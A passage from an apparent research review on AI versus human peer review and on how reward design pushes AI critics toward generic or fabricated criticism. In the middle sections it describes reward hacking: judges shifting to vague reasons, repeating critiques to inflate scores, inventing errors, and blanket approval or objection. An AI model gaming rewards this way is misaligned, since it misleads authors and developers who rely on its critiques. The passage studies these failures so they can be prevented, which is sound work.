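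- **Missing context:** The judge had first seen only the two reviews. When it also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

### Objections to the Harvard study

Heng Li, who doubts that planted errors are a good test of reviewing, has two main objections to this study. The first is that AI models make similar judgments, so one model's approval of another's review is weak evidence that the review is good. The second is that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge the scientific depth of a review. Li would rather have authors and reviewers judge the reviews.

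King and Worthington published before Li raised these points, but they anticipated the first. They chose a judge from a different company and ran the style and false-claim checks because they knew AI judges may favour AI prose and overrate fluent but generic reviews. These checks make it unlikely that polish alone produced the result, but they don't rule out that the judge and the AI reviewers share the same criteria for a good review. If GPT-5.5 gives higher ratings to reviews that cover many topics in an orderly way, the style check won't correct for that, because rewriting a human review in AI style doesn't add the topics it lacks.

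The AI reviews won by such a wide margin that the result should be treated with caution. Even a much better reviewer should sometimes miss the most important problem in a paper while a paid expert finds it. A judge that almost never picks the expert's review may be responding to something nearly all the AI reviews shared, such as their coverage. In Turner's account, the editors chose the human review 4 times in 30, which still strongly favors the AI reviews but is more believable.

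Passing the false-claim check is good evidence that a review avoids one kind of superficial criticism, the specific but false kind, such as D, about the pupils' ages. But generic criticisms such as A pass easily, so the check covers the first of the three steps but not the second.

It may also measure correctness differently from the scientists in the *Nature* study, who found AI reviewers less accurate than the best humans. Those scientists could mark a criticism as incorrect because it ignored the customs of the field, a fault that comparing the criticism with the manuscript would not reveal. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than any of the three models they graded, so both results may be right.

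Other critics have questioned the choice of papers, criteria and editors, and *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several of their complaints. King and Worthington describe the papers they used as ranging from statistical analyses to purely qualitative studies, but critics who read the appendix found very little qualitative work. An AI model generated the areas in which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody measured how well these matched the areas people would choose. The editors also appear not to have been specialists in the papers' subjects, which supports Li's second objection. Erz still believes that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them to review drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues.

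The study is strong evidence that Claude's reviews contained more accurate and useful advice for authors than editors expect from a good human reviewer. It is weaker evidence that Claude was better at identifying the most important flaws. The rapidPeer instructions asked for comprehensive help, so the judges reasonably rewarded breadth. An editor deciding whether to publish may care more about one serious flaw than about twenty suggestions, and King and Worthington did not test the reviews for that purpose.

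### Three comparisons from medicine and biology

Results from journals are more mixed. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal with 41 reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, used in a mode that lets them search and read at length before answering. Two researchers rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide their origin. Two editors then scored them from 0 to 2 in each of seven areas.

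The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The researchers count a significant AI advantage in five areas, including focus, balance and precision. The difference in a sixth area, understanding of the manuscript, also met their threshold for statistical significance, but they call it modest. Only politeness showed no clear difference.

Scores this close to the maximum show that the editors rarely found fault with the AI reviews, but not how good the reviews were. "Precision" also combines how specific a criticism is with whether it is accurate, so a vague but true criticism and a specific but false one might both get a middling score.

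The researchers gave more weight to whether a review's recommendation matched the journal's final decision. AI reviews matched it for 67.5 percent of manuscripts. The majority of human reviewers matched it for 71.9 percent of the 32 manuscripts on which they were not evenly split. Half of the manuscripts had been accepted, so guessing would have matched about 50 percent of the decisions. The comparison slightly favours the human reviewers, because the editors had read their reports before deciding. As the NeurIPS experiments showed, a match with one decision is weak evidence of a good review.

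*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, *EMBO Reports*, 2026) reports a survey in which authors preferred human reviews to AI reviews. They had submitted their papers to Review Commons, a service that reviews biology manuscripts independently of any journal. Alongside their human reviews, they received one from qed, an AI platform that breaks a paper into its claims and looks for gaps in the support for each. On average, 109 authors rated the human reviews higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and based on evidence. Human and AI reviews scored about the same for clarity and politeness.

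Two of the three researchers had founded qed, so they had reason to hope for a better result. But the test was hard for their product, because authors compared a single AI review with the combined reports of usually three people, who tend to raise mostly different points. The authors also knew which review came from AI, and the platform was in its first version, with training data that ended in October 2024.

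One respondent wanted to use AI before submission to anticipate the "stock critiques" that human reviewers might raise. This is a sensible use for generic criticism, because preparing answers in advance may save the author time.

The third study, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, covered 119 articles from *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. That was a reasonable description of many earlier systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the code check that impressed an expert in the *Nature* study. "ChatGPT" has also referred to models of very different ability, so the result should not be extended to the best current ones.

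### What people and models criticise

Researchers can compare the kinds of criticism in AI and human reviews instead of asking which reviews are better. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The study also used Gemma to label each weakness and question.

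A weakness counted as "high-order" if it concerned a paper's ideas, contribution, wider importance or limitations rather than its facts and procedures. In human reviews, 45 percent of the weaknesses were high-order, compared with 38 percent in Gemma's. Gemma more often explained why a problem mattered. On a five-point scale of how fully a reviewer argued a criticism, it averaged 1.75 and the human reviewers averaged 1.58. Both scores are low because many reviewers stated a weakness without giving evidence or reasons.

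Gemma's questions were more often about how something worked or how several parts of the paper connected, while human reviewers' questions more often pointed authors towards a specific improvement.

Yang and colleagues then gave Gemma a second prompt, which told it to concentrate on matters that experts care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, the results were:

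| | Human | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt made Gemma's criticisms look much more like careful arguments, but it barely changed what they were about, so they still didn't reflect an expert's priorities. Gemma's questions also became less useful for revising the paper.

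The labels should be treated with some caution. Yang and colleagues had people check 300 of them, and Gemma agreed only weakly with people on whether a weakness was properly reasoned (a kappa of 0.31). Another model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with people much more closely (0.73), and most of the main differences remained when Qwen did the labelling or wrote the reviews.

A high-order criticism isn't necessarily substantive. Criticism B, that the tutoring-app study has no test scores from before the trial, might count as procedural because it concerns the study's method. "The authors should discuss the wider significance of maths apps" would count as high-order, although it matters much less and would fit any paper about a maths app. The comparison therefore shows that Gemma and human reviewers tend to make different kinds of criticism, but not whose criticisms were more often right or important.

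### Why the results differ

Setting the main comparisons side by side makes some explanations more plausible than others:

| Comparison | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, with code and web search | Best and worst journal review of each paper | Scientists in the same subfield | GPT-5.2 had the highest share of substantive items |
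| Biswas and colleagues | Multi-stage system from 2025, with code and web search | Ordinary conference reviews | Authors, reviewers and chairs | AI better on six of nine criteria |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8, with and without web search | Paid experts | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI better on every measure |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, with research mode | Ordinary journal reviews | Two editors | AI better in most areas, level on decisions |
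| Lemberger and colleagues | First version of qed | Usually three journal-style reviews combined | Authors | Humans better on five of seven qualities |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | Ordinary conference reviews | AI labels | Different strengths |

The most obvious difference between the studies is the model they tested. The *EMBO Reports* survey, the clearest result in favour of people, tested an early product, and Gemma is much smaller than the leading models. The best results for AI come from stronger systems. The *Nature* study gave three AI reviewers identical tools and instructions, and the share of items that passed all three steps still ranged from 50 to 60 percent depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced the three it tested.

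Tools and prompts probably affect what a reviewer can find more than they affect the overall verdict. According to Turner, Claude Opus 4.8 won every comparison with the paid experts even when it had only their instructions. But a model that can't open a paper's code can't find the kind of inconsistency that GPT-5.2 found in the electron paper. A prompt that limits a review to five items can also make it more focused than one that asks for comprehensive feedback, because the model has to choose what to include.

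Differences between fields can't be the main explanation for the mixed results. Human reviewers did better than AI in one medical comparison and worse in another, and GPT-5.2 did well across the natural sciences in the *Nature* study. A subfield's customs may still be decisive for a particular paper, as the CERN example shows.

Who the judges were doesn't fully explain the results either. Authors at AAAI preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, contrary to Li's conclusion that AI review is generally worse "when you ask the authors or the reviewers". Authors in the *EMBO Reports* survey preferred the human reviews. One group compared AI reviews with ordinary single reviews that came with a score, the other compared them with several reviews combined, and the two groups judged different AI systems. Any of these differences could have reversed the preference.

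The size of the AI advantage seems to depend on who is judging. GPT-5.5 almost always preferred Claude's review to a paid expert's, and editors did so about 87 percent of the time. Specialists in the *Nature* study, who had graded every criticism first, thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human review in about half of cases. The reviews and models differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the figures are what one would expect if AI reviews look best to the judges who check them least.

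The effect of an AI review may also depend on whether authors have to respond to it. Li points out that authors at AAAI did not have to answer each of the AI's points, whereas authors at a life-science journal normally must. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better revisions. When advice is optional, an author can ignore a nitpick in seconds. If the journal requires a written reply to every comment, a review with five good criticisms and thirty trivial ones could take the author weeks to answer, even if all thirty are correct.

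## Why might training reward generic-sounding criticism?

A generic criticism is hard to prove wrong. If an AI reviewer writes that more experiments and baselines would strengthen the tutoring-app paper (criticism A), a grader who checks the paper will find nothing to contradict it. If the reviewer writes that the pupils' ages are missing (criticism D), the grader can find them in section 2. A model trained on this grader's scores would lose reward for D but not for A, and might gradually learn to write more criticisms like A.

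Training can also reward criticism for seeming specific. A grader who never opens the paper might be impressed by D because it sounds like a careful reader wrote it. A model trained on that grader's scores could learn to invent details.

### An illustration with invented rewards

Suppose a grader gives 0.7 points for any generic remark, because it is true and sounds sensible. A specific criticism earns 1 point if it is right, or if it is wrong and the grader doesn't notice. If the grader notices the mistake, the model loses 1 point. These numbers are made up to illustrate the incentives.

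If p is the chance that a specific criticism is right, and c is the chance that the grader catches a false one, the average reward for a specific criticism is

p + (1 − p)(1 − 2c) = 1 − 2c(1 − p).

If the grader catches every mistake, c is 1 and the average reward for a specific criticism is 2p − 1. This is more than the 0.7 for a generic remark only if p is above 0.85. A critic model whose specific criticisms were right 80 percent of the time would average only 0.6 points for them, so training would push it towards generic remarks. If the grader catches no mistakes, every specific criticism earns 1 point, so inventing a flaw earns the same reward as finding a real one and takes less work.

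| False criticisms the grader catches | How often a specific criticism must be right to beat a generic one |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 85% of the time |
| 50% | More than 70% |
| 25% | More than 40% |
| Under 15% | Never; even invented flaws earn more |

Stricter checking reduces the expected reward for invented criticism, but it also gives a critic that is often wrong more incentive to be vague. That incentive also depends on the reward for generic remarks. If the grader gave them 0.2 points instead of 0.7, specific criticism would earn more points on average under full checking once it was right more than 60 percent of the time.

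A critic could also learn to be specific about some subjects and vague about others. In the planted-error tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, AI reviewers were wrong most often about mathematics. If 70 percent of a critic's mathematical objections were right, they would average 0.4 points under full checking, and the critic would score higher by not criticizing the equations. Authors would then miss out on the correct objections.

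### Do reward models prefer vague answers?

The illustration assumes that graders are generous to vague text. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether this is true of the models that developers use as graders in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They studied five features of AI-written answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They call an answer vague if it makes many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones.

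To study vagueness, the researchers used 100 questions, mostly about research in natural language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to cover many aspects in little detail. It then rewrote the vague version to go deeper into one aspect at about the same length. Comparing two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways. Three of the researchers judged every pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

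The researchers then scored both versions with four reward models, all of the usual Bradley–Terry type. Their main measure, which they call miscalibration, is the share of pairs on which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

On average, the reward models disagreed with human judgments about vagueness more than 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the vague version about 61 percent of the time. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people more about vagueness than about most of the other features.

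The five features' average correlation with human preferences was slightly negative (−0.12), while their average correlation with a reward model's preferences was clearly positive (0.36). These averages don't show how strongly vagueness alone correlates with either set of preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong, and that reward models learn this from people's choices. The illustration above relies on this reasoning, but their experiment doesn't test it. The clearest imbalances they describe in the training data involve lists and jargon rather than vagueness. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent.

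The reward models may also have been responding to breadth. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the vague version sound comprehensive by mentioning a wider range of topics, and the vague answer in their printed example covers eight topics under separate headings. A review that lists eight one-line complaints would resemble this answer more than criticism A does.

The researchers partly corrected the bias. They took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and kept the same winner. After further training on 1,000 of these pairs, miscalibration for vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 9 to 36), while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Miscalibration had started above 50 percent, so the retrained models still disagreed with people on more than a quarter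 of the pairs.

Other graders have the opposite bias. In 2024, Junsoo Park and colleagues described a "concreteness bias", a tendency to overrate answers with specific details such as figures and citations. The reward models in the vagueness study were trained partly on a dataset that Park's team built to counter such biases, which may have led them to score vague answers higher than other reward models would.

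These experiments all used answers to questions, so they support the argument about criticism only by analogy. The closest evidence about reviews comes from PRISM, where the model that checked alleged flaws against the paper under review rarely rejected generic ones. However, PRISM measured finished reviews and did not train a reviewer.

### Rewarding the rating but not the review

More direct evidence comes from researchers who trained models to review papers. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, started with a small language model, trained it on example reviews, and then used reinforcement learning to improve it. One reward depended on how close the model's rating came to the average human rating:

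reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / (2σ²)).

Here s is the average human rating, ŝ is the model's rating, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the gap between them grows. If σ is 1, a perfect match earns 1 point, a rating one point off earns 0.61, and a rating two points off earns 0.14.

Zeng and colleagues found that this reward on its own led to overly generic reviews with little depth or useful advice. They took this as a sign that the model was not reasoning well enough. Judging by the formula, a simpler explanation is that the reward ignores the text of the review. Two reviews of the tutoring-app paper that both end with a rating of 5 earn the same reward, even if one contains only A and the other only B, the point about differences between the two schools. Finding B takes more work than writing A but earns no extra reward.

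The model's ratings could become generic too. When the researchers skipped the training on example reviews, its ratings converged on around 6. Many of the human averages were between 5 and 6, so a rating in that range was seldom far wrong, whatever the paper was like. To discourage this, the researchers used fewer papers with middling ratings and more with very high or low ones.

They also changed the reward to

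γ × rule score + (1 − γ) × judge's choice,

where γ sets the balance between the two parts. The rule score combines the rating reward with a penalty for missing sections. The judge's choice is 1 if an AI judge prefers the model's review to a reference review and 0 otherwise. The judge considers accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity. The resulting system beat earlier ones on 472 ICLR papers, both in how well its ratings matched human ratings and in another AI judge's scores for its text. The text of the review now affects the reward, but only through a judge that might be swayed by polished prose.

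Some newer reward systems also give credit for the presence of certain content. In *ProReviewer* (2026), one part of the reward checks for a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. Criticism A would pass the weakness check, although other parts of the reward cover depth and grounding in the reviewed paper. The quality reward in *REM-CTX* (2026) adds up nine scores, most of which estimate how fully a review addresses an aspect such as methods, praise or suggestions. Like the Review Quality Instrument, it can give a high score to a review that addresses all of these aspects but is wrong about them.

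### Rewarding the verdict but not the reasons

A similar problem affects AI judges that write a short critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Developers usually train these judges by rewarding choices that match a person's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can easily make the right choice for a bad reason, because there are only two options. In mathematics, by contrast, faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

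Researchers compared several models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which critiques were flawed, including its own, by checking whether they made the same main points as the human ones. Among critiques from models that had chosen the right answer, it judged 26 percent of its own flawed, compared with 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of those from a small model trained as a judge. Some of the critiques judged flawed may have raised valid points that people had missed.

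These figures show that the reward can reinforce bad critiques, but not that it makes critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether it does by following a judge through training. Before training, most of the judge's reasons cited concrete evidence, such as the location of an error. When the reward depended only on the final choice, the judge shifted towards vague criticisms such as "the code has a logical error" and generic comparisons such as "Response B is more detailed."

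The researchers also used an AI model to check the judge's reasons for seven kinds of flaw. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Claims that a reader could not check against the answers also became more common. The share of people's reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25 to 21 percent on the main test and from 24 to 17 percent on creative writing.

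Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained a second version of the judge, rewarding it only when it made the right choice and its reasons matched the human ones. One-sided praise almost disappeared, and 98.7 percent of this version's reasons cited evidence. During training, the two versions chose the right answer about equally often, so a developer who looked only at their choices would not have noticed that the first gave much worse reasons.

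This is the strongest evidence that a reward can make a critic more generic, because the researchers changed only the reward. But these judges were comparing chatbot answers, and a paper reviewer might respond differently.

Rewarding a critic without checking its reasons can also encourage specific but false criticism. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that lists the errors in a mathematical proof and scores the proof. At first, the model's reward depended on whether its score matched an expert's. The developers recognised that the model could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the errors. They added a second model to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the score.

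*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) comes closer to full checking. Experts marked where each proof goes wrong, and an AI model compares the reported errors with those marks and looks for false alarms. Such checking is easier for proofs than for papers, because experts can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is valid.

### Floods and repetition

Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for raising the same points as a human critic. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the judge also raised. The judge learned to produce too many critiques, which increased its reward during training but lowered its performance on other tests.

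They then used F1, which combines recall with precision. If each point matches at most one other, F1 is

2 × matches / (judge's points + human critic's points).

Suppose the human critic raised five points. One critique makes 5 claims, 3 of which match, and another makes 30 claims, 4 of which match:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matches from 5 claims | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
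| 4 matches from 30 claims | 4/30 = 0.13 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.23 |

The critique with 30 claims has higher recall, but the shorter one has a much higher F1. In the researchers' basic design, a judge that chose correctly earned a bonus if F1 was above 0.5, so only the shorter critique would have earned it.

Late in a longer training run, the judge began raising its reward in another way, by repeating the same critique. Its responses became very long, and its choices became less accurate. Repetition could raise the reward if the scoring model counted every copy as a new match. Suppose a judge made one valid point and repeated it five times. Counting the point once would give an F1 of 2 × 1 / (1 + 5), or 0.33. Counting all five copies as matches would give 2 × 5 / (5 + 5), or 1. The researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

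The judge trained with human critiques wrote more varied criticism than one trained only on right and wrong choices. On the same test questions, it used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633. It used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the other judge relied more on "clear", "comprehensive" and "specific". The larger vocabulary suggests that the judge was relying less on a template, though it doesn't make the criticism correct.

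Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, developed the method further. One model lists the points that a good critique of two answers should make, and another labels each point as matched, missing or misstated. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these labels, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Missing a point lowers a critique's score less than misstating it. With three matches out of five, the score is 0.75 if the critique leaves out the other two points and 0.60 if it gets them wrong. A critic that is unsure about a point can therefore score higher by leaving it out. Mentioning the point vaguely scores no better than omitting it, because an incomplete point counts as missing.

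The formula doesn't penalise claims that aren't on the list. If the critique with 30 claims matched four of the five points and left out the fifth, it would score 0.89, ahead of the shorter critique's 0.75. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report that their judge exploited this, and its choices improved on all seven tests they used. Still, the example shows that two formulas called F1 can reward very different behaviour.

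*ConsistRM* (2026) describes another method, which doesn't need human critiques. A judge writes several critiques of the same answers, and those that most resemble the others earn a reward. This is meant to make the judge's evaluations more stable, but it might also favour generic remarks. If most of the critiques ask for more detail and only one notices a false claim, those asking for more detail are more likely to earn the reward. Critiques would also earn a reward for mentioning an obvious error if they all mentioned it, so the effect would depend on how hard the errors are to find.

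### Learning from generic human reviews

Models that write reviews often learn from human reviews before reinforcement learning. According to Wu and colleagues, this stage mainly teaches them style and structure. Some human reviews are generic, so a model that imitates them can learn to write generic reviews too.

Imitating human reviews can also make a model's criticism more generic than the reviews themselves. Suppose 10 out of 100 human reviews ask for more baselines, and each of the other 90 names a different flaw unique to its paper. A model that can't find those flaws can still learn that requests for baselines appear in 10 percent of reviews and each other criticism in only 1 percent. If the model always writes the most likely criticism, it will ask for baselines in all 100 reviews. Developers usually let models vary their output, which weakens the effect.

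This is an inference about how imitation works and has not been measured, but it fits existing evidence. Fichtl and colleagues counted stock phrases and found the most common ones in a much larger share of Llama's reviews than of human reviews.

In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training reviews matter. They trained one version of a small model on reviewers' original comments and another on comments that GPT-5.4 had rewritten using the authors' rebuttals, which often showed how the authors planned to fix the problem. Each rewritten comment stated a specific flaw and suggested what to change, where and how.

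The first model scored 0.27 on an automatic measure of specificity, and the second scored 0.96. The comparison probably overstates how generic the original reviews were, because GPT-5.4 also gave the comments a clearer structure, and the reference answers in the test came from rebuttals too. Ma and colleagues add that even this kind of training can produce "fluent but generic" comments, so they then used reinforcement learning.

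A model trained only on criticisms also never sees a case with nothing to criticise. Ma and colleagues tested their final model on 360 pairs, each combining a paper with a type of weakness it did not appear to have. The model correctly raised no objection in 78 percent of cases and criticised the paper in the rest. The best of the other systems did considerably worse.

Developers can also build imitation into the reward. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) rewards a model for writing text similar to human reviews, which it treats as the gold standard. A common complaint is more likely than an original one to resemble what a human reviewer wrote, so this reward could favour generic criticism even when an original point is better. The reward also covers citations and the use of search tools, which may reduce the effect.

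### Why trained models aren't always vague

Training does not inevitably make criticism vague. GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers pointed to specific figures, tables and sections far more often than human reviews did. In the *Nature* study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists complained more often about false claims that a paper lacked something than about vague or wordy criticism. This suggests that false precision may now be the bigger problem for the strongest models. But the models in both studies had instructions to cite evidence, and neither study can link a fault to a particular reward.

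OpenAI's CriticGPT is another partial exception. It found more real bugs than people did, but it also invented more. Its reward came from programmers who knew where one bug was, which helped them confirm that a critique had found that bug, but not necessarily that the critique's other claims were true.

Rewarding a critique for how good the following revision is doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because a generic critique can get credit for the reviser's skill. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) also make this point in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*.

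*ActReview* also reports mixed results from reinforcement learning. A reward based on one fixed rubric for every paper lowered three of four quality scores. Using an AI judge's opinion directly as the reward raised all four, including the one for how useful the model's suggestions were, which rose from 65.2 to 72.4. This seems to contradict the idea that training on a judge's opinion leads to empty criticism. However, GPT-5.4 both judged text during training and scored the models in the evaluation, so the improvement could partly reflect its preferences.

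The final version, trained with a separate rubric for each weakness, had the highest scores, but its score on the automatic measure of specificity fell from 0.96 before reinforcement learning to 0.57. Some of that drop may come from the model making fewer claims per case, 1.24 instead of 1.74. Human graders still slightly preferred its criticisms to GPT-5.1's for being specific and grounded in the paper, choosing them about 56 percent of the time, with ties counted as half.

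## What makes critiques more substantive?

Developers can discourage generic criticism by rewarding a critic for results that vague comments rarely produce, such as a better revision. They can also change how the critic works, for example by making it collect evidence before writing or giving it an opponent. Human reviewers can get feedback on their own reviews. Experiments support each of these methods to some degree, but none of them prevents all empty criticism.

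### Rewarding the better revision

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics on how much their critiques helped. Their method is called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO) and works like this:

1. A model answers a request, and the critic writes four critiques of the answer.
2. The answering model writes five revisions in response to each critique.
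3. An AI judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, in both orders. The revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original.
4. The average of these ten scores is the critique's utility, which serves as its reward.

The judge compares answers, so a critique gains nothing by sounding expert. Training then adjusts the critic until, as nearly as possible,

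log(new probability of the critique / old probability) = utility/β − log Z.

Here β controls how far training moves the critic, and Z is the average of exp(utility/β) over the four critiques of the same answer. If the four utilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and β is 1, log Z is about 0.54. The best critique should therefore become 1.43 times as likely as before (e^(0.9 − 0.54)), and the worst 0.64 times as likely.

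Yu and colleagues compared this with the more common method, in which the same AI judge reads two critiques and picks the better one. The table gives their results for critics built on LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The first column is the share of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the original answers, counting ties as half. The second is the share of correct answers on MATH, a set of math problems with known solutions.

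| Critique used for the revision | Revision preferred | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None, original answer kept | n/a | 17.1% |
| None, model revises unaided | 72.6% | 22.9% |
| From the untrained critic | 75.8% | 25.4% |
| From the critic trained on AI preferences | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| From the RCO critic | 84.3% | 32.3% |

The critic trained on AI preferences was about as useful as no critic. Yu and colleagues also used four other models as critics. Preference training worked better for some of them, but RCO produced more useful critiques than preference training for all five models.

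People also compared critiques of 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critique to the untrained critic's by 48 to 17 percent, but to the preference-trained critic's by only 38.0 to 29.5 percent, with the rest ties, which suggests that preference training had made critiques more appealing. When people compared the resulting revisions, however, RCO led both critics by just over 20 percentage points, so the more appealing critiques had not produced better revisions. The researchers found that the preference-trained critic often analysed errors more thoroughly but made vaguer suggestions and sometimes criticised the wrong thing.

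As with RealCritic, an empty critique can score well because the reviser is skilled. If a model improves its answer 73 percent of the time without help, a critique that only tells it to try again may have a utility of about 0.73. RCO partly avoids this by comparing critiques of the same answer. If a specific critique leads to better revisions than a vague one, training makes the specific one more likely and the vague one less likely. But if all four critiques are equally vague and equally useful, the formula leaves their probabilities unchanged. Training can therefore make specific critiques more common only if the critic already writes them occasionally.

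### Why judging and helping need separate rewards

A critic also has to recognise when an answer is already right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding critics only for the revised answers does not teach this well. They trained critics on mathematics problems with known answers and tried several rewards. One gave a critique 1 point if the revised answer was right. Another gave 1 point if the revision corrected a wrong answer and 0.2 points if a right answer stayed right.

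The first reward made the critic too cautious. It learned to avoid spoiling right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. With the second reward, the critic fixed more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. Every reward tested made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 answers are right. When the critic objects to answers, the revising model corrects 10 of the 40 wrong ones and makes 15 of the 60 right ones wrong.

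| What the critic does | Points for right revised answers | Points with extra weight on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 60 | 12 |
| Objects to every answer | 55 | 19 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 70 | 22 |

A critic does best under both rewards if it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, it gets more reward by approving every answer under the first and objecting to every answer under the second. Both habits are generic because the verdict doesn't depend on what the answer says.

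Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point if it correctly judges whether the original answer is right, and nothing otherwise. In the second, it earns 1 point if the revised answer is right and another 0.2 points for correctly judging the original. A penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic also helps it keep what it has learned.

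Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 45.7 percent of MATH questions correctly without a critic and 58.4 percent with a critic based on the same model. The best competing method reached 54.1 percent. The critic's verdicts were right 85.2 percent of the time, compared with at most 71.4 percent for the other methods.

Separate tests with a smaller 3B model support using both stages, though the differences on MATH were small. Accuracy fell from 48.6 to 47.6 percent without the first stage and to 45.9 percent without the second. It fell to 47.3 percent when the second stage no longer rewarded or protected correct verdicts.

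The first stage alone could reward empty criticism, since "This answer contains an error" earns full marks whenever it is true. The second stage makes this less likely by requiring the critique to help correct the answer. But both stages need an answer key, and there isn't one for whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence.

### Filtering out lucky critiques

A critic may be useful even if it can't do the task itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models criticised answers from larger ones. In one test, the larger model solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt, and 45 after revising its answers using critiques from a model that solved only 24.

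One experiment tested how much the quality of a critique matters by reusing a single critique for up to 16 answers to the same question. The critique was one that had helped fix a wrong answer, one that had made a right answer wrong, or one picked at random. A question counted as solved if any of the final answers was right.

| Condition | Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
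|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Harmful critique reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Random critique reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Helpful critique reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On the science questions, a helpful critique clearly beat a harmful one. On the instruction-following test, even answers revised after harmful critiques scored about 10 points higher than the originals. The comparison doesn't include revision without a critique, so some of that gain may come from having a second try.

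The helpful critiques also worked for answers they weren't written about, which complicates the substitution test. A general reminder can lead to a better answer without identifying a fault in the current one. For example, "Check what happens if a class has no pupils" could apply to many programs that average test scores, but it would still help a programmer who had forgotten this case.

Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the stronger model. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as guidance. They added the second requirement because a correct result may have nothing to do with the critique. If the original answer was already right, "Check your reasoning carefully" will meet the first requirement as long as the model's revision doesn't make the answer wrong.

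The larger model then learned to answer as it would have with the critique, but without seeing it. On 121 science questions kept out of training, its average accuracy rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 percent, then fell to 39.3 percent by the end. On the instruction-following test, it rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7 percent and stayed close to that. Jin and colleagues report results only with both checks, so the benefit of the usefulness check is unknown. That check also again relies on judging the critique's text, so a polished but vague critique might pass. The method trains the model that answers, so it doesn't directly improve the critic.

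### Criteria written for one paper

Ma and colleagues used authors' rebuttals to make reviewers' comments more specific before training ActReview on them. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper did not justify using two techniques together. The authors replied that each technique had a different role and pointed to their experiments. GPT-5.4 used this exchange to write a more precise criticism that the paper does not show whether the combination works better than either technique alone. It also suggested testing the techniques separately and together under identical settings.

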